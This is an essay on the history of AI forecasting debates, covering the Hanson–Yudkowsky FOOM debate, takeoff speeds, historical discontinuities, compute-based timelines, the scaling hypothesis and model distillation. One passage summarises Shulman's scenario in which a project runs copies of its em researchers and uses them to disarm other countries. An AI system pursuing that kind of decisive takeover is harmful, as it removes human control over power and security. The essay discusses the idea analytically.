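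Hanson expected the first ems to be very expensive to run. The team that made them would look for shortcuts, find enormous savings early on, and then work harder for each further one. At some point an em of, say, a lawyer would cost less than a lawyer's salary. Selling copies would risk leaking the technology, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Ems would then spread through the economy like any other cheap substitute for labour. Wages would fall suddenly, and the returns to capital and property would rise. He advised people to diversify what they owned before this happened.

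Carl Shulman, who contributed a guest post to the debate, thought that ems could produce a sudden takeoff of their own. Once an em was cheaper than an engineer, he argued, the project would do better to run copies of its own engineers than to sell them. In the version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman set this out with three quantities. The project's stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years it has spent on improving ems. Its hardware, h, is the amount of computing it owns, and its efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers it can run on each unit of hardware. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

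ds/dt = h · e

and efficiency depends in turn on knowledge. A project with 1,000 units of hardware and five researchers on each gains 5,000 researcher-years every year. If these double its efficiency, it gains 10,000 the next year on the same machines.

Steady growth requires efficiency (e) to rise with s at just the right rate. If efficiency rises more slowly, progress becomes very slow, and if the project gets ten times the hardware, progress speeds up dramatically. Shulman pointed out that a government could supply the hardware at once by handing over much of its country's server capacity. The project might then have the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins, and might use them to disarm every other country before anyone else had ems.

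Hanson told Shulman that this sounded like a "crazy paranoid rant". He thought ems would displace workers by being cheaper, as many inventions had, and that companies and countries would adopt them for the usual reason, profit. Shulman answered that countries trade with and tax other people because those people's work is worth something, and that this reason for restraint would disappear if ems did all the work for less than it costs to feed a person. Yudkowsky added that any slow enough FOOM is "indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and said that anyone who expected a particular one to be different had to explain why.

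### AlphaGo Zero

Nine years later the two of them had a new case to argue about. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, whereas its predecessors had begun by studying human experts' games. After three days of practice it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips.

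Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that the knowledge Go players had accumulated over centuries and taught to their children was a good example of what Hanson meant by content. DeepMind had discarded all of it, and the program had improved. DeepMind also had not needed components from a market of specialised suppliers, since the new design was simpler than the old one. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, although no program had rewritten itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted such rapid progress and would have lost money betting against it.

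Yudkowsky also recognized the obvious objection that Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate unlimited practice, which it can't do in medicine or politics. He thought this left Hanson's side relying on a new assumption, that facts about the real world are very slow to learn even for a machine that gets through centuries of human learning in three days. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

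Hanson replied that the debate had always been about whether one small system could outperform the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not about single games. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at something, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another good one. But software that did complicated jobs had always combined many such tools with a lot of detail. He expected the same of AGI, so one more simple tool did little to change his view.

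Several readers thought Hanson gave the result too little weight. DeepMind had removed a lot of detail from a working system and made it better, and the same kind of neural network had recently done well at recognising images and playing video games. Hanson didn't accept that these networks were useful for a wider range of tasks than earlier tools. He said better evidence would be the amount of complexity in the strongest and broadest systems people had built. One reader who leaned towards his view said they would change their mind if AI systems kept getting more capable for a long time without getting more complicated.

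### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

By then the best-known defender of gradual progress was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, whose essay "Takeoff speeds" appeared in February 2018. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it as reviving some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

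He offered a definition that people could check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. The growth rates follow from the doubling times:

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
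| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name. China's economy grew by about 14% in 2007, one of its best years, and Christiano's slow takeoff requires the world economy to grow by an average of 19% a year for four years. In a fast takeoff, as he described it, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore expect AI to change the world more before superintelligence arrives than people who expect a fast one do. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argued that readers would take the phrase to mean that AGI was a long way off, and recommended "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

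Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and it will have nearly as much effect on the economy and on military power. If the best AI can make the economy grow by 100% a year, an earlier one should be able to make it grow by perhaps 50%, and he thought the gap between them would probably be years. So whoever builds the first superintelligence will build it in a world that weaker AI has already transformed, with rivals who have nearly the same technology.

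He answered most objections by arguing that a weaker version would come first. If an AGI would improve itself, a worse AGI would already be improving itself more slowly. If a lab could get a sudden jump by training a much larger model, someone would have trained a medium-sized one first. He granted that nuclear weapons were a large exception, but physicists had strong reasons to expect that jump, and he had not found reasons nearly as strong for AI.

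Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees. He explained that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, and that the ability to do science came later, largely as a side effect of other changes. Engineers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected this explanation along with the second step of the basic argument.

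*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI could fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because world output depends on how much people use AI as well as how good it is. Suppose AI starts at a hundredth of 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After three years, world output is up by only 19%. It rises by 78% in the fourth year and more than quintuples in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins about ten months before any four-year doubling is complete, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate.

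### How often technologies jump

Christiano's argument assumes that technologies usually improve without sudden leaps. The research project AI Impacts tried to find out how often such leaps happen. According to Discover, it offered between $50 and $500 for good historical examples. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, was also collecting the arguments for sudden progress in AI. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), published on the same day as "Takeoff speeds", she was disappointed by how seldom the debate had changed anyone's mind.

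AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project kept expanding until 2020, measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's output has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new model reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

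Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. The first atomic bombs equaled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable equaled about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending messages across the ocean. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large and robust jump.

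*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers trends that the researchers chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably much lower than a third. Some results also depend on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a curve that was already bending upwards.

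Large jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings. Eleven of those 16 trends had one, compared with none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Even the atomic bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever engineers are really trying to improve, although six trends is a very small sample.

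Two of the trends were in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest when AlexNet won in 2012, a victory that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. But the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

The study is less reassuring about the pace of progress after a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material is superconducting (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material broke the record in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

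### Takeoff views and software experience

Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, suspected that people who had built large software systems were less inclined to believe in a sudden leap in AI. In a graph on his website, Reducing Suffering (2014), he plotted forecasters' views on takeoff against their years of commercial software work. Yudkowsky, with about two and a half years, and Bostrom, with none, both expected a fast takeoff. Matt Mahoney, with 30 years, expected automation to take decades of global effort.

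The graph fits Tomasik's suspicion but is weak evidence for it. He chose people whose views he already knew, and the list eventually reached only 23. Several positions were guesses. He gave Bill Gates "around ~20 years" to allow for time spent running Microsoft, and he inferred that Elon Musk expected a fast takeoff from how worried Musk was about AGI. Gates was on the side of a rapid leap despite his experience. The two main defenders of gradual progress don't fit the pattern either, since Tomasik could confirm only about three years of commercial work for Hanson, and Christiano was still a graduate student.

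Experience may also mislead. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Tomasik that the Uber drivers he asked were not worried about self-driving cars, and that accountants gave him blank stares about blockchain. A LessWrong reader similarly argued that programmers know well how hard software is to improve but have never seen a machine more capable than themselves try to improve it.

Tomasik thought Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI researchers was more informative. They asked respondents to assume that human-level AI exists and to estimate the chance that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

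## The case for forecasting from computing power

The takeoff debate was about what would happen once AI reached roughly human level, not when it would get there. The best-known way to predict the date was to estimate how much calculation the human brain does and when an affordable computer would match it. Kurzweil and Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most to popularise this method.

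### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with a part of the nervous system whose job he could compare with existing programs. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement before it passes anything to the brain. Robot vision programs do the same with video. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the comparison to estimate the power of the whole brain:

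1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges and movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

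The third step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently. Moravec expected programs to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not to simulate each neuron. His estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he agreed was probably too few to simulate them individually.

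Anyone who thought the details of each cell mattered would get a far larger estimate of the computing power needed. In a Physics Forums thread that shares its title with Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, one participant quoted a 1985 magazine article. According to the article, a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of activity in a single retinal nerve cell. The simulation would therefore run more than 10,000 times slower than the cell itself.

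Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined positions about as fast as an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check would have worked almost as well for an estimate several times larger or smaller.

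Moravec's estimate had already grown a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled getting 10^12 operations a second in the early 1970s by counting the brain's switching operations. He got 10^13 in the 1980s from the retina and the number of neurons in the brain, and 10^14 in the 1990s by using the brain's volume instead. His forecast dates also changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. When no such effort came, he began to ask when ordinary researchers would be able to afford the hardware.

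### When $1,000 would buy a brain

In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could, and he thought human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

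Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 every year. The trend began before the silicon chip, with mechanical calculators, and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil expected chipmakers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, but given this history he thought another technology would continue the trend, probably circuits built in three dimensions.

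Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but it delays the forecast date by less than eight years if computers double in speed every year.

The table shows when each target would come within reach, starting from the 500 MIPS that Moravec gave for a typical robotics program in 1998.

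| Computing power doubles every | Moravec's brain (100 million MIPS) | Kurzweil's brain (20 billion MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2049 |

This counts each of Kurzweil's calculations as one instruction. He expected special-purpose circuits to do them at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors, which would make his dates earlier. His essay gives 2023 in one place and "around 2020" in another. The doubling time affects the forecast much more than the estimate of the brain's computing power does. A forecaster who expected a doubling every year and misjudged the brain's computing power by a factor of ten would miss by about three years. If the doubling time was really two years, the same forecaster would miss by at least 17.

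### From hardware to intelligence

Neither man thought a fast computer would be intelligent by itself. Moravec expected the software to follow because of the history of AI, which he thought most people had misread. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS, which by Moravec's measure barely matched an insect. Early AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in the world, but later ones had smaller budgets shared among more groups, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

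Robots improved as their hardware did. A program running at 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) could follow a white line, and one running at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space. More powerful programs had too many settings for people to adjust by hand, so these programs increasingly learned from examples. He expected manufacturers to train programs on very large computers, then copy the results into robots with much smaller ones.

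His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Yudkowsky's estimate of ten missing insights belongs to the same tradition.

Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination were on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. In a magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, he also predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. So Moravec expected machines that could do everything people do to arrive at least twenty years after the hardware became affordable.

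Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". For the software, he preferred to copy the brain's design. Researchers could freeze a brain just before or after death, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. By 2030, he thought, robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan a living brain from inside. He also expected computers to understand what they read by the 2010s. People could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Once one machine had learned something, any number of others could copy that knowledge.

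In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts says he chose that date because he expected computers by then to do far more calculation than all human minds combined.

### How the forecast spread

The forecast was easy to pass on because anyone could follow a line on a chart. In February 2001, members of the Extropians list were discussing Kurzweil's essay, which one subscriber called "a pretty good essay". J. R. Molloy then posted the text to the list in case it disappeared from the web. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, also had a discussion forum.

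Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* repeated Moravec's calculation and discussed what would happen if researchers found the "secret sauce" of AI only after enough hardware to run a human mind had become cheap and plentiful. People on the forums called this situation a hardware overhang, and Yudkowsky thought it already existed.

Urban's first essay on superintelligence, published in 2015, put the brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations a second, a figure Kurzweil had adopted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. According to Urban, $1,000 bought about a trillionth of that in 1985, a billionth in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. At that rate, $1,000 would buy the full amount by 2025. Urban added that computing power alone would not make a computer intelligent, and described several ways to develop the necessary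 software, including copying the brain and imitating evolution.

On r/singularity and r/Futurology, people shared Kurzweil's charts and argued over his two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. By the late 2010s, r/singularity also had yearly threads in which members posted their own dates. These threads can show that some people held a view, but not how common it was, because only those who felt like answering did. *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), a sceptical blog post, described the usual expectation as sometime in the 2040s. It also pointed out that Vinge had predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within about thirty years, so that forecast was nearly due.

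### Shane Legg's forecast

A few people combined the hardware trend with a specific idea of the software. One was Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and in 2009 was studying neuroscience at University College London, a year before he co-founded DeepMind. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, turned this prediction into a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

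Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help with that too, by making ideas easier to test and allowing a successful algorithm to be less efficient.

Legg was optimistic about the algorithms because of what he had learned about the brain. Neuroscientists had found that it uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and that it adjusts its expectations much as some existing programs did. He thought each such discovery greatly reduced the number of designs that AGI researchers had to consider. He didn't expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, soon enough to help, but he guessed that within ten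 years researchers would build neural networks and similar learning systems that could take its place.

Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range of dates needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist who thought Legg was badly wrong. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He said that the few people he knew who followed both AGI and neuroscience had estimates roughly similar to his, but admitted they were probably a biased sample.

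Legg's range later widened. In a 2011 interview with a LessWrong member, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he repeated his 2025 and 2028 figures and said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having them programmed in.

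### The brain as a learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) made a similar case to LessWrong readers after neural networks had begun to win competitions in image and speech recognition. Many of the site's founding essays drew on evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a collection of specialised tools that evolved one by one. If that is right, AI researchers might have to work out each tool separately. Cannell argued instead that evolution built mainly one general learning system, and that nearly everything else in an adult mind comes from experience.

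His best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the same kind of edge detectors as ordinary visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which brain scans show they process largely in areas that sighted people use for vision.

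If the learning system was simple and general, the remaining question was how large a network people could afford to train. Cannell wrote that a single graphics processor could run a network with about 10 billion connections. The brain has about 100 trillion, so matching it would take around 10,000 processors, which a large organisation could buy. He concluded that AGI "could be surprisingly close" and might appear suddenly. Even so, he thought recent progress supported Hanson's side of the debate about content and architecture.

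One reader pointed out that damage to a particular area of the brain can leave someone unable to recognise faces, and that many animals can do complicated things almost from birth. Cannell answered that damaging a computer's hardware also destroys the software stored there, and that short-lived animals with small brains rely more on instinct because they have less time to learn. The same reader noted that neural networks needed a million labelled images to learn what a person could learn from far fewer. This objection was harder to answer, because it suggested that people are born with useful knowledge that the networks lacked. Another critic wrote that nobody thought larger networks alone would solve the remaining problems, and expected researchers to need new architectures.

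### Why most of LessWrong was unconvinced

Many LessWrong members accepted that computers would soon match the brain's computing power but didn't think this helped much in predicting when AI would arrive. If Yudkowsky was right that an old desktop computer might be enough, people had had the necessary hardware for years and still hadn't built AI. They thought AI would come when someone understood intelligence well enough to program it, and that nobody could predict when that would be from computer prices.

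Others doubted the chart itself. Until the mid-2000s, each new processor carried out a single sequence of steps faster than the last. That speed then stagnated, and manufacturers mostly added processors that worked side by side, which doesn't help with a task in which every step depends on the one before. In a LessWrong discussion in 2013, Shulman distrusted Kurzweil's dates partly because of this stagnation and slow improvement in brain scanning. He added that components on chips would approach the size of atoms within 10 to 20 years. Software for games, speech and vision was improving, but not at an increasing rate, and in many areas it looked decades away from human performance. Shulman thought human-level AI was about as likely to arrive after the 2080s as before.

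Yudkowsky was astonished, and said that if AGI took until 2120, he would conclude that Moore's law had almost stopped by the 2030s and that academic AI research had stagnated, among many other things. So although he rejected using hardware prices to predict when AGI would arrive, he still relied on hardware getting better.

Legg answered the point about serial speed in the comments on his 2009 forecast. He explained that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its speed, so a chip with 100 processors, each running at a tenth of the speed, would use the same energy as one fast processor and do ten times as much work, provided the task could be divided. Graphics processors were already moving toward this design, and the brain, with its billions of slow neurons, was a much more extreme example of it.

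The record of neural networks also gave little reason to accept the view. In 2010 their supporters could point to little more than recognizing handwritten digits and some improvements in speech recognition. Sceptics were not impressed by the comparison with the brain either. One of Cannell's critics complained that people said "this is how the brain works" about whichever AI technique was fashionable, then said it about another a few years later.

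Yudkowsky accepted that neural networks might work but objected that nobody could understand what was going on inside them. A trained network is a huge table of numbers, and a researcher can't tell from reading them what the system is trying to do. The Singularity Institute also wanted proofs that a system's goals would stay unchanged, and there was no obvious way to get them from a neural network. His objection was about safety and gave no reason to think that less cautious people would fail to make neural networks work.

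### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong member, had thought forecasts from computing power seemed like "numerology", because no known algorithm became generally intelligent when given more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 changed this in May 2020. It was a neural network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, 117 times as many as its predecessor, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Users found that it could do arithmetic, translate or unscramble words after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any further training.

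Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that Moravec, Legg and a few others had been predicting this. According to the strong version of the hypothesis, researchers need only a simple network that keeps improving as it grows. If they train larger and larger versions of it on varied data, more sophisticated abilities will emerge because those abilities help with the task.

The essay explained why predicting text might be enough. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to correct its guess for each character. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the program's sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. Much of the remaining gap comes from rare mistakes, such as writing that ice cream will melt in a freezer or that a dead character has spoken. Learning to match "he" and "she"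 to the right names saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average, although any reader would notice a mismatch. Gwern argued that a program could remove the last of these errors only by understanding what it was reading about.

For years, Gwern had found this argument logically sound but unconvincing, because a program might need more text than people had ever written, or might go on memorising facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 made both failures look less likely, since the measured error was still falling predictably as the networks grew. Gwern estimated that the training had cost only around $5 million, so companies could afford to spend much more. But the trend predicted only the size of the error. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that GPT-3's new abilities would appear in a network of that size, or who could say what a network 100 times larger would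 learn.

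## What drove progress: insights, computing power or human data

By 2023, language models were good enough to test some of the old predictions about how people would build AI. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023) reread about 700 pages of debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson from 2008 to 2013 and graded the predictions that could now be checked against strong evidence. Using a single document made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst statements. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whose followers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

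| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI programs or ems? | AI programs | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily exchange what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs converged | Hanson |
| Would improvements in one project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
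| What would matter most? | Algorithms | Compute and detailed knowledge | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Not much, given the right design | Yes, a great deal | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though someone who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Even these predictions were painful to find. One commenter remarked that a prediction may have been astrology if people still argue, after its time is up, about whether it came true.

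### Cyc and ems

Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts, was the easiest to grade. Yudkowsky had proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names inside it with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but he thought Cyc would contain no knowledge of the real world, though it might still count and check some simple logic. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. The company behind Cyc still has customers, as 1a3orn noted, but language models do nearly everything better. They also learn by reading from the start, which undermines the reasoning behind the project.

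One reader thought 1a3orn had judged Hanson too leniently. The reader argued that Hanson liked Cyc because he expected intelligence to need a lot of custom engineering for each skill, and that someone who believed this should have expected large neural networks to fail. The criticism is fair and also applies to the later questions. Hanson was right that an AI would need an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, but he greatly overestimated how much of it people would have to organise themselves.

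Yudkowsky also did better than Hanson on ems (human brains run as software). 1a3orn gave him only a little credit for this, because both men had been very unsure about dates and Hanson had only slightly favoured ems. The case for Yudkowsky's view is stronger now, because AI programs do a growing share of skilled work and nobody has created an em.

### What one system can learn from another

Yudkowsky thought that just giving two AI designs a common language for facts would take an immense amount of work. Hanson expected the designs to converge, and they did. Nearly every leading system now uses some version of the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. 1a3orn pointed out that developers could adapt a language model to handle images without much difficulty. They could even average the numbers inside two image generators that shared a design and training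 data, and get a sensible mixture of both.

Several readers thought this point should have gone to Yudkowsky. One said that labs mostly retrained their systems from scratch, which should have astonished Hanson. Another thought that two language models could share almost nothing except by one training on the other's output. Others replied that researchers had averaged the weights of language models too, but this seemed to work only for models with the same starting point and early training.

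The exception, training one model on another's output, has since become important. AI companies call this distillation, and it works even between models from different companies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek also used R1's output to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the version with 32 billion adjustable numbers scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough for this kind of training.

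Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models without permission. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from patchy evidence that distillation, or training on another model's output, lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less compute.

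The evidence therefore favors Hanson more strongly than it did in 2023, although he expected firms to buy compatible parts from one another. In distillation, the second model learns from text the first one writes, without taking any of its parts. Ordinary text serves as the common language that Yudkowsky thought would be so hard to set up.

1a3orn was even more confident that improvements would spread between projects, because a better Transformer would help with speech, images and text, and improving AI hardware had become an enormous business. One reader objected that this misread Yudkowsky, who had been writing about changes an AI makes to its own code. But Yudkowsky had also expected rival projects' designs to be too different for such changes to spread, and most projects now use nearly the same design.

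Later events support 1a3orn here too. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI's rough figures suggest that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1. Copying still takes work, though. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just take other labs' discoveries.

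### Algorithms against compute

Yudkowsky did worst on compute, since he had thought an old desktop computer might be enough. 1a3orn answered with the history of neural networks since 2012. In 1a3orn's view, the most important thing about AlexNet was that it ran on graphics processors, which made it possible to train a much larger network in a week. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute in large training runs doubled about every six months, and researchers nearly always needed the extra compute to get better results.

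Training compute has kept growing at nearly the same pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale".

This supports Moravec, Legg and Gwern, who had expected compute to matter this much. But most of the growth in compute came from buying far more chips and running them for longer, not from the trend toward cheaper computing that Moravec and Kurzweil had extended. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by only 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, cheaper chips would have supplied about ten times as much compute over the period in which training compute grew 10,000-fold. Moravec had doubted that anyone would use such expensive hardware to do a person's work. His doubt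 made sense for a machine that replaces one worker, but millions of people can share a language model. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Several of 1a3orn's readers thought the verdict undervalued algorithms. One suggested that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented the Transformer if they had been given today's chips, but might have made rapid progress even with their own computers if they had been given today's research papers instead. Another pointed out that, by Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms were improving faster than compute was growing.

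Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a lab needs each year to train a model of the same ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all of about three or four times less. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which studied prices for open models only, to limit the effects of competition, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this figure depended mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

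In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, and was 80% confident that the true figure lay between twofold and 50-fold. Ho multiplies this gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in "effective compute". If efficiency improves threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and efficiency accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improves tenfold, as Ho guessed, it accounts for about 60%.

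Taken at face value, the higher figure would put Yudkowsky slightly ahead. Ho gave two reasons for doubting that better algorithms explain it. First, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's training a million times more efficient, but the two designs are not that different. Second, Ho thought much of the gain came from better training data. Companies now filter their text heavily and use other models to write more of it.

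Ho's other reason was that the best ideas bring their full benefit only at large scale. In one set of experiments, a small Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network to do equally well. With 30 times as much training compute, the advantage grew to 26 times. If that trend continued, the advantage would be over 20,000 times for a training run of 10^23 calculations, which is still well below the largest runs of recent years. That is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments used at least 100,000 times less compute than such a run. Still, the growing advantage weakens the thought experiment about 2008, because researchers then would have had the Transformer but not the computers that make it so useful.

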